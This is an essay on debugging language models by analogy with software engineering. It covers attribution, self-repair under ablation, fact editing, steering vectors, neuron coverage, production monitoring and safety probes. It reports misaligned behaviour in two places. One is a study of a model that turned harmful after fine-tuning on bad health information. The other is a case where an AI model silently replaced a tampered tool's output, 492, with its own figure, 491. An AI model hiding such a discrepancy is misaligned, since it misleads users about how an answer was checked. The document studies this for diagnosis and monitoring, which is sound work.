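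A wrong answer is easier to diagnose once someone knows how the model produces a right one. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) traces a number-comparison task through a model. One attention head copies the first number's value to the position of the second. Twelve neurons, six in each of two neighbouring layers, then compare the values, and a single direction in the residual stream encodes the position of the larger number. The researchers checked this by replacing the numbers' representations with others during a run. The answer usually changed to fit the new values, but the replacement worked much less well when they froze the twelve neurons at their original activations.

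A map like that could partly serve as a specification. With a map of how Llama compares decimals, a researcher could check whether 9.8 and 9.11 reach the comparing neurons as the right quantities, whether those neurons favour the right number, and whether the model's answer matches it. Monitor's users had no such map, so they had to look for activity that seemed irrelevant.

### Good and bad answers to the same prompt

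OpenAI researchers have since analyzed whole answers with a method closer to spectrum-based localization. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) began with a model that had been further trained on inaccurate health information. As an unintended side effect, the model sometimes gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects too. They repeatedly sampled its answers to the same prompts and collected 35 pairs, each with one misaligned and one acceptable answer.

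Engineers would compare this to a flaky test, which passes on some runs and fails on others with no change to the code. The randomness that makes flaky tests a nuisance in software is useful here because both answers in a pair follow the same prompt, so the subject and the wording can't explain the difference between them.

The researchers wanted to know which latents of a sparse autoencoder made the bad answers more likely. They define a latent's effect by mean ablation, which replaces its activity with its average over many prompts. Let $z_{i,t}$ be the strength of latent $i$'s direction in the activations at token $t$ of the prompt, $\bar z_i$ its average strength, and $L$ the loss on the answer, which rises as the answer becomes less probable. The effect is then

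$$\text{effect}_{i,t}=L(z_{i,t}:=\bar z_i)-L(z_{i,t})$$

The first term is the loss when the latent takes its average strength, and the second is the loss in the normal run. If the loss goes up, the latent had been helping to produce the answer. The autoencoder typically has two million latents, too many to ablate one by one, so the researchers use a gradient estimate (a first-order Taylor expansion), where $g_{i,t}$ is the gradient of the loss along the latent's direction:

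$$\text{effect}_{i,t}\approx-g_{i,t}\,(z_{i,t}-\bar z_i)$$

For example, suppose a latent's direction has a value of 3.0 in the prompt and 0.5 on average, and the loss gradient along it is −0.2 for the misaligned answer. The estimate is $0.2\times2.5=0.5$, so removing the latent's extra activity should raise the loss on that answer by 0.5. If the gradient is +0.04 for the acceptable answer, the estimate for that answer is −0.1. The difference is 0.6, and the researchers average such differences over the prompt's tokens and over all the pairs. A latent that helps produce any fluent English sentence has similar estimates for both answers, so they mostly cancel.

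Because gradient estimates can be badly wrong, Dupre la Tour and Mossing used this one only to shortlist 100 latents, then tested each by steering. They suppressed the latent in the misaligned model, or raised it in a separate model that behaved well, and had GPT-5 grade the new answers. Many of the latents changed the rate of misaligned answers in the expected direction. Some had readable associations, such as "fraudulent", "hypocrisy" and "immoral".

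An earlier OpenAI method picked latents by how much their activations differed between a misaligned model and a well-behaved one. A shortlist of 100 made that way contained fewer latents that could steer the behaviour than the newer method's shortlist, and their average effect was smaller. As with Monitor's two views, a large change in activity is a poorer guide to causes than an estimate of influence. The newer method also needs only one model to make its shortlist, which helps when no well-behaved version exists.

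Dupre la Tour and Mossing also distinguish causes that could produce an answer from causes that did. The gradient alone finds latents that would push towards the bad answer if they were activated. Multiplying the gradient by each latent's actual activity limits the list to latents that were active in the prompt. An engineer investigating a crash needs the second kind of list, because many lines of code could crash a program under conditions that never arose.

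In their second case, a model sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. The researchers collected 148 pairs of answers, and the same latent ranked first as before. Raising its activation in a well-behaved model increased misaligned answers by 53% in the first case and undesirable endorsement by 40% in the second, more than any other latent on either shortlist. Its associated words include "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable". GPT-5 described the passages that activated it most as long political arguments, and the steered answers as provocative and aggressive. The researchers named it the "provocative" feature.

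The same latent ranked first for two quite different faults. It may be a shared cause of both, or raising it far enough may increase many kinds of bad behaviour, much as cutting the power to a server room will reproduce almost any outage. Its high attribution on real prompts favours a shared cause, because that score depends on how active the latent was without steering. The 53% and 40% figures can't distinguish between the two explanations, since they come from artificially raising the latent in a model that didn't have the fault.

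### Parts that cover for each other

Removing a suspected component is the most direct test of whether it caused a fault, but the test can fail when another component takes over its work. Many web services keep a standby copy of an important server, and a monitoring program sends requests to the standby if the main server stops answering. Engineers call this failover. An engineer who unplugged the main server to find out what depended on it might see no effect and conclude that it did nothing. In practice she knows about the standby, because a colleague set it up and the system logs the switch.

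Language models behave similarly, though nobody designed them to. In the GPT-2 small task about Mary and John, three attention heads contribute much of the model's preference for "Mary". The model's score for "Mary" normally exceeds its score for "John" by 2.57. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that ablating all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Ablating the three and the eight together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

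Any score that considers one component at a time fails when there is redundancy of this kind. If either of two neurons is enough to produce an answer, removing one changes nothing, so both look irrelevant. Gong and colleagues prove a stronger result, that a perfectly dormant backup and a truly irrelevant component can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model. No score built from those three quantities can tell them apart, including the attribution scores behind Monitor and OpenAI's shortlist.

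Their own method measures each head's ablation effect with and without the main heads in place, then ranks heads by how much the effect grows when the main heads are removed. It ranked a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score that used only the intact model. But the researcher has to specify the main heads first. When the team instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the success rate fell to about 40%, which is worse than chance.

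Compensation also occurs in models other than GPT-2. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated one layer at a time in a seven-billion-parameter model while it completed factual statements, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. When they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the right answer. Some late MLPs, which normally suppress the leading token, also did so less strongly. In the middle layers, these two responses together made up for about 70% of the loss.

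Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same tendency for single attention heads, on general text and in several families of models. They compared what a head adds directly to the correct token's score with what the score loses when they ablate the head. If a head adds 0.5 and the score drops by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3. The amount made up varied widely between tokens, and sometimes the model did better without the head. Perhaps 30% of the effect came from the model rescaling the residual stream to a standard size before scoring tokens. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling magnifies everything that remains.

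That component doesn't switch on when another fails, and a study from October 2026 argues that the rest of the compensation doesn't either. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, gave four models statements to judge true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers varied the signal in these core neurons gradually and measured how much other components contributed to the verdict. For most of the components they tested, the contribution $E$ followed a straight line:

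$$E(\lambda)=\text{own}+\gamma\lambda$$

The dose $\lambda$ is 1 in a normal run, 0 when the core neurons favour neither verdict, and −1 when they hold the values they would have for the opposite statement. The slope $\gamma$ is a fixed property of the component. For instance, a component with $\text{own}=1$ and $\gamma=-3$ works against the verdict in a normal run ($E=-2$) and supports it once the core signal has gone ($E=1$). The component subtracts in proportion to the core signal throughout, but an observer who looked only at those two points would think that a backup had switched on. Similarly, somebody who pays 70% tax and loses €100 of salary is only €30 worse off, because their tax automatically falls by €70.

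Of 81 components that the core neurons could influence, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The lines also predicted contributions at held-back intermediate doses. Seven of the ten testable heads in the Mary and John task followed the same rule, all with negative slopes. This is good evidence against the failover picture for these components, but it comes mainly from one task with a one-word answer, and the researchers had picked their candidates because the weights linked them to words about truth and falsity.

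Ahmad and colleagues also show that setting a neuron to zero may not remove its signal. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 3 for a true statement and 1 for its false counterpart, so its neutral value is 2. Zero is then a dose of −2, which is beyond the value for "false", so zeroing the neuron on a true statement pushes the verdict further towards "false" than the false statement would. The 500 neurons that Meng and colleagues zeroed in Llama may also have had neutral values well above or below zero. If so, part of the improvement could have come from pushing the model towards the right answer rather than from removing something that had misled it.

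Even a careful intervention seldom identifies a single cause. Many of the latents OpenAI shortlisted could each change how often the model misbehaved. The core neurons in the true-or-false task account for only a little over half of the effect, and in models with two core neurons, disturbing both changes the other components more than disturbing either alone. The size of a component's effect therefore depends on what the researcher has already removed.

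McGrath and colleagues ask whether the layer that produces an answer in the intact model is responsible for it, or the layers that compensate when that layer is lost. An engineer can answer the same question about her two servers because someone made one the main server and the other its standby. The layers of a language model have no assigned roles like these, so a researcher has to decide what counts as the cause before she can look for it.

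## Repairing the model and testing the repair

After finding the line that rounds voucher discounts down to whole euros, the shop's engineer changes it to round to the nearest cent and reruns all ten checkout tests. The four that failed should now pass, and the other six should still pass. Rerunning those six is called regression testing, and it catches repairs that break something else. Researchers can also edit a network's weights or steer its activations, then test the altered model on other prompts. But the part of a network that produces a wrong answer may not be the best part to change, and nobody has a list of everything the rest of the network should do.

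### Where a fact is and where to edit it

Researchers who correct facts in language models had assumed that they should find the weights that store a fact, then change them. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption on GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, using 652 facts the model already completed correctly.

They located each fact with a method called causal tracing. In one of their examples, the model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" at a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" cuts this to 0.001. The researchers then rerun the noisy prompt, but copy in the outputs of a few neighbouring MLPs from the clean run. If "Seattle" recovers, those layers carried information about the fact. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that returns:

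$$\text{tracing effect}=\frac{p_{\text{restored}}-p_{\text{noisy}}}{p_{\text{clean}}-p_{\text{noisy}}}$$

If copying in some layers raised the probability to 0.462, for example, their effect would be 0.5.

Next, the researchers edited the facts with ROME, a method that changes one weight matrix in one MLP. The edits inserted falsehoods, such as the claim that a university in Madrid is in Sweden. The rewrite score measures how much an edit raised the probability of the false answer, as a fraction of the largest possible rise.

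Edits at a given layer generally worked no better for the facts that tracing located there, although they should have if the best place to edit a fact is where it is stored. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

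ROME scored 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain within any one layer. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. Across all the combinations, the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left much more to explain, yet tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. The link was clearest in a task designed to resemble tracing, in which the edited model had to answer a noisy prompt correctly, but tracing still added only about 3 points.

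Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that an edit to one layer can override what the others contribute. The shop's engineer could similarly leave the rounding line alone and add the missing cents back just before the receipt prints. The total would be correct, but she would know it was a workaround because a programmer had made the rounding line responsible for the discount, whereas GPT-J's layers have no such assigned responsibilities.

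Later studies have found a closer link in some models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines two models, LLaDA and Dream, that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, the layers with the largest tracing effects were also the best to edit (rank correlation 0.98). In Dream, the correlation was 0.33, because edits kept working well in later layers where the tracing effect had faded. These figures compare averages for whole layers, which is an easier test than predicting the best layer for each fact. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) reports that the layers it located were important for making image-and-text models forget particular people while keeping other knowledge. *From Latents to Wires* (2026) proposes searching for the components that produce an unwanted output, since these may differ from the ones that store the underlying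 fact. Tracing may therefore help researchers shortlist layers in some models, but they still have to try the edits.

### Edits at random places

Researchers also often treat a successful edit as evidence that they found the right component. Wang and Veitch (2025) show in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* that this inference can be misleading. They repeated an earlier experiment meant to make Alpaca-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, answer questions more truthfully.

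The earlier method trained a probe on each of the model's 1,024 attention heads to distinguish true answers from false ones. It then added a fixed vector to the output of each of the 16 heads with the most accurate probes, and the model's answers became more truthful. When Wang and Veitch did the same to 16 random heads, it often had no noticeable effect. That looked like strong evidence that the chosen heads were related to truthfulness.

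They then replaced the fixed vectors with the best edit they could find by training, still restricted to 16 heads. At the chosen heads, this worked about as well as fine-tuning the whole model, but it often worked equally well at the random heads. They also tried 24 randomly selected heads one at a time. Five were as effective alone, although none of the five had an especially accurate probe. The chosen heads probably looked special because the original method used the same activation statistics to select the heads and to calculate the vectors.

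This result covers one trait in one fairly old model. It also matters less for ablation, because a trained edit can write new information into a head that previously had nothing to do with the behaviour, whereas zeroing the Bible-verse neurons in Llama gave the researchers far less freedom. Ablation can also be quite selective. According to *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), ablating particular attention heads can remove particular capabilities. But if a trained edit succeeds almost anywhere, its success is weak evidence of where the fault was.

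### Steering the wrong way

A corrected line of code applies the same rule to every voucher order. Steering is much less predictable. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) showed this with Llama-2-7B-chat and 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each testing one behaviour. For honesty, a question might be "Is the sky often blue?", with "Yes" as the answer that matches the behaviour.

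To make a steering vector, the researchers recorded the residual stream at layer 13 for matching answers ($y^+$) and non-matching answers ($y^-$) to the same questions, then averaged the differences:

$$s=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[a(x_i,y_i^+)-a(x_i,y_i^-)\big]$$

They added $s$ to the stream on new questions and measured whether the matching answer's score rose relative to the other answer's. It rose on average, but steering moved the scores the wrong way on about a third of the questions. The proportion ranged from 3% for the most reliable behaviour to 50% for the least, where steering was as likely to work against the behaviour as for it. A shift in the wrong direction doesn't necessarily change the model's answer.

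Braun and colleagues can partly predict which behaviours will be hard to steer. Steering worked better when the individual differences in the formula pointed in similar directions, and when matching and non-matching answers were well separated along $s$. An engineer could check both before using a vector. In a related master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) concludes that one straight direction is often too simple to represent a behaviour. More flexible methods might do better. The experiments cover only one model from 2023 and only multiple-choice questions, so the proportions may differ for current models writing ordinary text.

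### A case against the debugging analogy

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, describe three ways in which attempts to repair a model through its features go wrong:

- Features can be non-specific, so that changing one alters several behaviours.
- They can be inconsistent, so that the same change has different effects on similar inputs.
- They can be underdetermined, so that several features seem to control a behaviour and nothing shows which one is the real cause.

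Under these conditions, they write, "the debugging analogy collapses", because the feature no longer behaves like a stable component.

There is evidence for all of these problems. OpenAI's "provocative" latent ranked first for two quite different faults, which suggests that it isn't specific to either. Braun and colleagues' results show inconsistency. Wang and Veitch's five interchangeable heads show underdetermination, as do the steering vectors that Braun and colleagues made for the same behaviours using seven kinds of prompt. These vectors worked about equally well, but some pointed in nearly unrelated directions, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07.

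Lee and colleagues also cite a feature for refusing requests that was found in chat conversations but did not carry over to ordinary web text. They imagine a translation model trained on text in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that fires for male doctors could represent the profession or the gender, and no one could tell which from that text alone. The model may be choosing masculine words because of a stereotype if the neuron represents the profession, but the same activity is harmless if it represents gender.

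Ordinary software also has non-specific and underdetermined parts. An online shop may use one function to format all its prices, so changing it affects the basket, the receipt and the refund page. There may also be several lines where a fix would work. Engineers manage because they can find every caller of the function and know what each part is for. Inconsistency is harder to reconcile with the analogy. If a patch helps one order and harms another, an engineer can step through the code for both and find the condition that separates them. When a steering vector helps with one question and hurts with another, a researcher usually has no such condition to find.

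Lee and colleagues grant that interpretation sometimes fixes problems. In one example, designers required a model that assessed knee arthritis from X-rays to use concepts chosen by experts. Correcting those concepts significantly improved the model, but such concepts don't transfer easily to other tasks. The second example is Sieve, a set of sparse autoencoders trained on code. Adjusting its features for regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text, improved a model's performance on tasks that involved them. In both cases the target was narrow and success was easy to define. Lee and colleagues think debugging in general requires a stable causal unit, predictable effects and clear criteria for success. They judge that none of four common families of methods yet meets all their scientific standards.

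### Proving that a repair holds

Another programme in interpretability makes debuggability the field's main goal and sets a higher bar for it. A researcher would start by defining a bounded set of inputs, the domain, and then do three things:

1. Localization: find the mechanism behind a failure and search the domain for counterexamples, meaning inputs where the failure occurs without the mechanism or the mechanism is active without the failure.
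2. Intervention: change the mechanism so that the failure disappears throughout the domain, without other damage there.
3. Certification: prove that the result holds for every input in the domain, including those nobody tested.

The programme aims to prove that a particular repair holds across the domain, not that a model will never produce harmful output. Similarly, engineers can prove that a particular routine in a web browser uses memory safely, though nobody can prove that the browser will never crash. The programme also doesn't require the mechanism to be the only possible cause, which partly answers the problem of underdetermination. If five attention heads are equally good places for a repair, any of them can be used, as long as the repair provably holds across the domain.

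Researchers have demonstrated parts of the first two steps on full-sized language models, as in Anthropic's experiment with Dallas and Austin. The team tested only selected prompts, so other prompts could still provide counterexamples.

Certification is easiest when the domain is small enough to test completely. For instance, somebody could check a repair to Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition on the same 10,000 sums that Anthropic used to check its labels. Complete testing quickly becomes impossible for ordinary text. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about $10^{51}$ possible prompts of ten tokens.

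For larger domains, the programme relies on solvers such as Reluplex and Marabou, which prove statements about a network without running it on every input. Reluplex's best-known demonstration used aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each. GPT-2 XL has about a thousand times as many, and its attention heads are a major obstacle for these solvers. Supporters suggest replacing standard attention with versions that are easier to verify, or extracting small circuits and proving statements about them. Neither approach works at scale yet, so certifying language models remains a goal. A proof about an extracted circuit also covers the whole model only if the rest of the model can't bypass that circuit.

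### Correcting the data

In *EIS II*, an essay from a series on interpretability for engineers, the AI researcher Stephen Casper questions whether engineers should look inside the network at all. He starts with a failure from 2015, when users found that a Google image-recognition service often labelled Black people as gorillas.

Casper imagines two researchers who try to fix this. Alice studies the network closely and identifies neurons and weights that seem to process human and gorilla faces. Someone edits the model as her hypothesis suggests, but the hypothesis is slightly wrong, and the model now labels many gorillas as humans. Bob knows nothing about neural networks. He looks at the training data, notices how few images of Black people it contains, and suggests adding more and retraining. This mostly fixes the problem without side effects.

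Casper says the data really did lack Black people, but he invented both repairs, so the parable illustrates what could happen and isn't evidence that either method works better. A commenter pointed out that Google's actual solution, at least as of 2018, was to stop the service from labelling anything as a gorilla. Software companies do much the same when they switch off a faulty feature.

The parable also suggests a different analogy between networks and software. Olah compares a model's weights to a compiled program. Programmers usually fix a compiled program by correcting its source code and compiling it again, rather than by editing it directly. For a trained network, the closest thing to source code may be the training data and the training program. On this view, Alice was patching the compiled program, which is difficult and risky in ordinary software too.

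Training data are still a poor substitute for source code. A programmer who changes one line and recompiles can usually predict what will differ, whereas retraining can change every weight in the network. Retraining a large model is also expensive. The data don't specify what the model should do in new situations either. The OpenAI model that learned from inaccurate health information went on to give harmful answers about other subjects, and an engineer could not have found this problem by searching the data for those answers. Looking inside the model may help in such cases by revealing an unexpected effect of training while there is still time to change the data.

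Silico, Goodfire's tool for adjusting models during training, is based on roughly this idea. The description of Silico as a debugger comes from Goodfire's promise and a journalist's summary of it. Independent evidence would have to show how often Silico's adjustments fix the intended fault, what else they change, and whether correcting the data without Silico would have worked as well.

### Regression tests for edited facts

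Hase and colleagues' rewrite score covers only the first part of the engineer's test, whether the repair worked. They use two other scores that resemble a small regression suite. The paraphrase score checks that an edit to "Paris is located in" also changes the answer to "Paris is situated in". The neighbourhood score checks that the edit leaves similar subjects alone, so that Marseille stays in France. If $p$ is the probability of the new answer for Marseille before the edit and $p'$ the probability afterwards, the score is

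$$1-\frac{|p'-p|}{0.5+|p-0.5|}$$

A rise from 0.01 to 0.21 gives $1-0.20/0.99\approx0.80$, and no change gives 1.

These checks are necessary because of how the edit works. An MLP multiplies its neurons' activations $m$ by a matrix $W$ and adds the result to the residual stream. ROME changes the matrix by adding the product of two vectors, $u$ and $c$:

$$(W+u\,c^{\top})\,m=Wm+(c\cdot m)\,u$$

The edit therefore adds the vector $u$ to the output in proportion to $c\cdot m$, the overlap between $c$ and the current activations. If the overlap is 1 for Paris and 0.2 for Marseille, the output for Marseille changes a fifth as much. ROME uses statistics from a large body of text to keep the overlap small for other subjects, but it can't make the overlap zero for every possible prompt. A programmer, by contrast, can write a condition that applies to only one voucher code.

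Damage may also build up over many edits. *Model Editing at Scale Leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli, 2024) reports this effect, and *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) cites several attempts to make models withstand repeated editing. Testing a few neighbouring facts after each edit could easily miss slow damage elsewhere. The shop's engineer can narrow down what to retest by checking which parts of the program use the line she changed. In a transformer, all later layers read the residual stream, so any of the model's abilities might need retesting.

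### Counting active neurons

Software engineers measure code coverage, the proportion of a program's lines or branches that at least one test runs. A branch is one of the paths the program can take at a decision, such as the checkout's path for staff or its path for everyone else. If no test uses a staff discount, the staff branch shows up as uncovered, and the engineer knows that her tests would miss any fault in it. Coverage doesn't prove that the code is right, since the test with the €5 voucher ran the faulty rounding line and still passed.

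*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced a counterpart for networks called neuron coverage. A neuron counts as covered if its activation exceeds a threshold $t$ for at least one test input:

$$\text{code coverage}=\frac{\text{lines run by some test}}{\text{all lines}},\qquad \text{neuron coverage}=\frac{|\{n:\text{out}(n,x)>t\ \text{for some}\ x\in T\}|}{|N|}$$

Here $T$ is the set of test inputs, $N$ is the set of neurons, and $\text{out}(n,x)$ is the activation of neuron $n$ on input $x$, rescaled within its layer to lie between 0 and 1.

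Ordinary code coverage is nearly useless for testing a neural network, because the program that runs the network executes almost the same lines for every image. Neuron coverage does vary from image to image. A standard test set of 10,000 handwritten digits covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks, which suggested that the usual tests left much of each network untested.

DeepXplore creates further tests by altering images so that they activate more neurons and make networks trained for the same task disagree. If two networks read the same digit differently, at least one is wrong, so DeepXplore can find errors without being given the right answer. It can't find errors that all the networks share.

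The approach assumes that tests with higher neuron coverage find more faults. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, using 2,095 sets of test images for eight networks that classified digits, classified photographs or steered a car. They took two standard methods for altering an image slightly so that a network gets it wrong, and added a term that rewarded more varied neuron activity, which raised coverage. They then counted how many altered images still fooled the network.

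Only 2 of the 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and the number of errors found, while 33 showed a negative one. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural, with coverage and naturalness negatively correlated in 44 results. In 21 results, higher coverage came with errors concentrated in fewer of the possible answers.

Some of this may be due to the method. An algorithm that has to raise coverage and cause errors at the same time may get worse at causing errors, even if coverage is a reasonable measure of tests produced in other ways. Harel-Canada and colleagues report a lack of correlation but don't claim that neuron coverage is useless. They warn against making it the goal of test generation and point out that earlier research had raised similar doubts about code coverage in ordinary software.

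Other studies support the warning. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that earlier high-coverage tests probably found faults because the search that produced them was designed to fool the network, not because of the coverage itself. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a replication study, found that methods guided by coverage uncovered fewer defects than methods that followed the network's gradients directly.

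The measure's weakness comes partly from treating an active neuron like a covered branch. A neuron below the threshold has still run, unlike the code in an uncovered branch. Coverage also depends on where the threshold is set, as DeepFault's scores do. In a six-neuron example from Harel-Canada and colleagues, the same activations give 67% coverage with a threshold of 0 and 17% with a threshold of 0.75.

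The comparison is closer for networks in which each neuron sets negative values to zero, since that step works like an `if` statement. But a network's answer depends on many neurons together. A network with 150 such neurons has up to $2^{150}$, or about $10^{45}$, combinations of zero and non-zero activations. A few images could activate every neuron once while testing almost none of these combinations. Large programs also have more paths than anyone can test, but their programmers wrote each branch for a particular case and kept many parts separate, so testing the parts individually is informative.

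Researchers have tried to improve the measure. *TensorFuzz* (2018) describes a version that divides each neuron's range into sections and checks whether the tests reach all of them. A 2023 measure called Neural Coverage (NLC) has no thresholds and calculates how much the neurons' activations vary, individually and together. *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding tests can lower this measure, even though the suite then tests more. If two tests give a neuron activations of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests that give 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5.

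NLC ignores any test that lowers its score, so the final score depends on the order of the tests. Running the tests with 5 and −5 first gives 62.5, and running them last gives 100. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, changing the order lowered the result by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so an engineer can't use it to decide when she has tested enough. Kim and colleagues think a continuous measure without these faults may be possible, perhaps one based on the volume of activation space that the tests reach, but that it could be hard to compute.

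## Watching models in production

Tests cover only the inputs someone thought to include, so companies also watch their software after release. Vendors and researchers now use "observability" for three different ways of watching language models. Service telemetry records how long each request took, how many tokens it used and whether it failed. Transcript analysis examines what an agent wrote and did (an agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code runner). Activation monitoring reads the numbers the model computes internally as it runs.

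### The tool that returned 492

The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a case in which researchers tampered with a code tool so that it returned 492. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 491, which it had calculated itself, and didn't mention the discrepancy. The answer was correct, but a user would have assumed it came from the tool. If the tool had been right and the model's arithmetic wrong, the same behaviour would have produced a wrong answer that looked as if code had checked it.

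If a company runs its own agent for customers, its telemetry probably follows OpenTelemetry, an open-source standard for what telemetry should contain. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* define fields for the model requested, the model that replied, the tokens in and out, the reason the model stopped and the type of any error. They also define an operation name for running a tool, `execute_tool`. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI metrics* add measurements such as the time to the first token. The conventions are still in development, but they are easy to adopt. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, shows a one-line set-up for programs that call OpenAI's models.

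For this run, the telemetry would show a model call, a tool call and another model call, with no errors. An engineer could learn from it whether a tool had timed out, a reply had hit its length limit, or the provider had substituted a different model. She would not find the numbers 492 and 491 there. OpenTelemetry makes recording message text optional and warns that this text is likely to contain personal data.

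The transcript contains both numbers, but someone has to find them, and a single agent transcript can have hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts*. Transluce's tool Docent uses a language model to read transcripts. In a typical analysis from Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, the engineer writes a question, such as whether the agent tried to open files that don't exist. The language model answers it for each transcript separately, and a further step groups the answers by cause. Here she could ask whether the final answer matched the tool's output and, if not, whether the agent mentioned the mismatch. Docent can also search the data recorded with each run, and according to Transluce's *Docent Agent*, its reports cite the runs behind every claim.

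This would show the mismatch and how often it occurs, but not why. The model might have miscopied the number, given the tool's result too little weight, or arrived at 491 before the tool returned, and any of these could produce the same text. If the engineer asks the model why, she gets more text that may also be wrong.

Activations could help separate the explanations. For instance, if the model already represented 491 before the tool's reply arrived, a copying error would be unlikely. The researchers in this case were using natural language autoencoders, whose descriptions often contain false details, so an engineer would need to confirm any description another way. She would also need access to the model's activations and a reason to examine this run out of millions, which would probably come from the transcript.

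Ordinary telemetry is sometimes enough to explain a drop in performance. Transluce gives an example on *3b1b Talent*, a page on the website of the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown. GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points lower than the older GPT-5 Codex on Terminal-Bench, a test for agents. Docent traced the drop to time-outs, which stopped 49% of the newer model's runs and 29% of the older one's. Ordinary telemetry records time-outs, so an engineer could have found the same difference from a chart without reading any transcripts.

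### Sisodia's five layers

In April 2026, Sisodia (2026), in *AI Observability for Large Language Model Systems*, divided the field more finely:

| Layer | What engineers watch | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Model internals | Activations and attention patterns | Access to the model's internals |
| Confidence | How sure the model claims to be | Changes to the model's training |
| Behaviour | Reasoning text, tool calls, answers | The text alone |
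| Operations | The service's metrics, logs and traces | The telemetry |
| Infrastructure | Timings inside the GPUs and between machines | Profiling tools on the machines |

Service telemetry covers the two bottom layers, and transcript analysis covers behaviour. Confidence is an addition. Language models can state how sure they are of an answer, but the number is often unreliable. Sisodia describes a training method from MIT that rewards a model for being right and penalises misplaced confidence:

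$$R=c-(q-c)^2$$

Here $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the model's stated confidence. Suppose a model is right half the time on some kind of question. Claiming 90% confidence scores 0.99 when the answer is right and −0.81 when it is wrong, an average of 0.09. Claiming 50% scores 0.75 or −0.25, an average of 0.25, so the accurate claim scores higher. On one set of questions, the method cut the typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy from 37 percentage points to 3. A service could then send low-confidence answers to a person. This resembles a program that reports its own health, except that the model learns to produce the report in training instead of a programmer coding it.

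Sisodia's main complaint is that no existing system connects the layers. If a model reports low confidence, an engineer can't tell whether the question was hard or the GPU was short of memory. The example isn't ideal because a memory shortage usually makes a serving engine slower, not less accurate. The complaint also rests on a survey of only five research papers and Sisodia's own monitoring tool. But the 491 case supports the broader point, because the symptom appeared only in the transcript and the likely cause only in the activations.

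The records are easy to join because OpenTelemetry has a field for the conversation's identifier and the recording tool DMI-Lib stores activations with the request they came from. Interpreting a joined record is harder. Sisodia lists other gaps: researchers have no shared benchmark for monitoring a model's internals, engineers set most thresholds by hand, and nobody has a good method for dividing a monitoring budget between the layers.

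### A probe as an alert

In live services, engineers most often use activations to detect one kind of request, a much narrower task than searching for causes. They train a probe to recognise such requests and raise an alert when the probe's score is high. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind did this for requests that seek help with cyberattacks.

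They began with prompts that experts or other processes had labelled as attacks or as harmless. The model under protection, Gemini 2.5 Flash, processed each prompt, and the researchers saved a vector $x_j$ for every token from a layer near the middle. The simplest probe has one list of weights $w$ and a constant $b$. It multiplies each token's vector by the weights and averages the results over the $n$ tokens:

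$$f=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w\cdot x_j,\qquad \text{alert if }\ \sigma(f+b)>\tau$$

The function $\sigma$ converts the score into a number between 0 and 1, and $\tau$ is the threshold. For example, if $f$ is 2.5 and $b$ is −1, the result is $\sigma(1.5)\approx0.82$, which raises an alert at a threshold of 0.8 but not at 0.9. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until attacks tend to score high and harmless prompts low. After an alert, the service can take protective action instead of continuing with its answer.

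The researchers chose the threshold on separate data, weighting each kind of mistake by how bad they judged it to be: 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. Attacks are much rarer than ordinary requests, so a small rate of false alarms would affect far more people than a small rate of misses.

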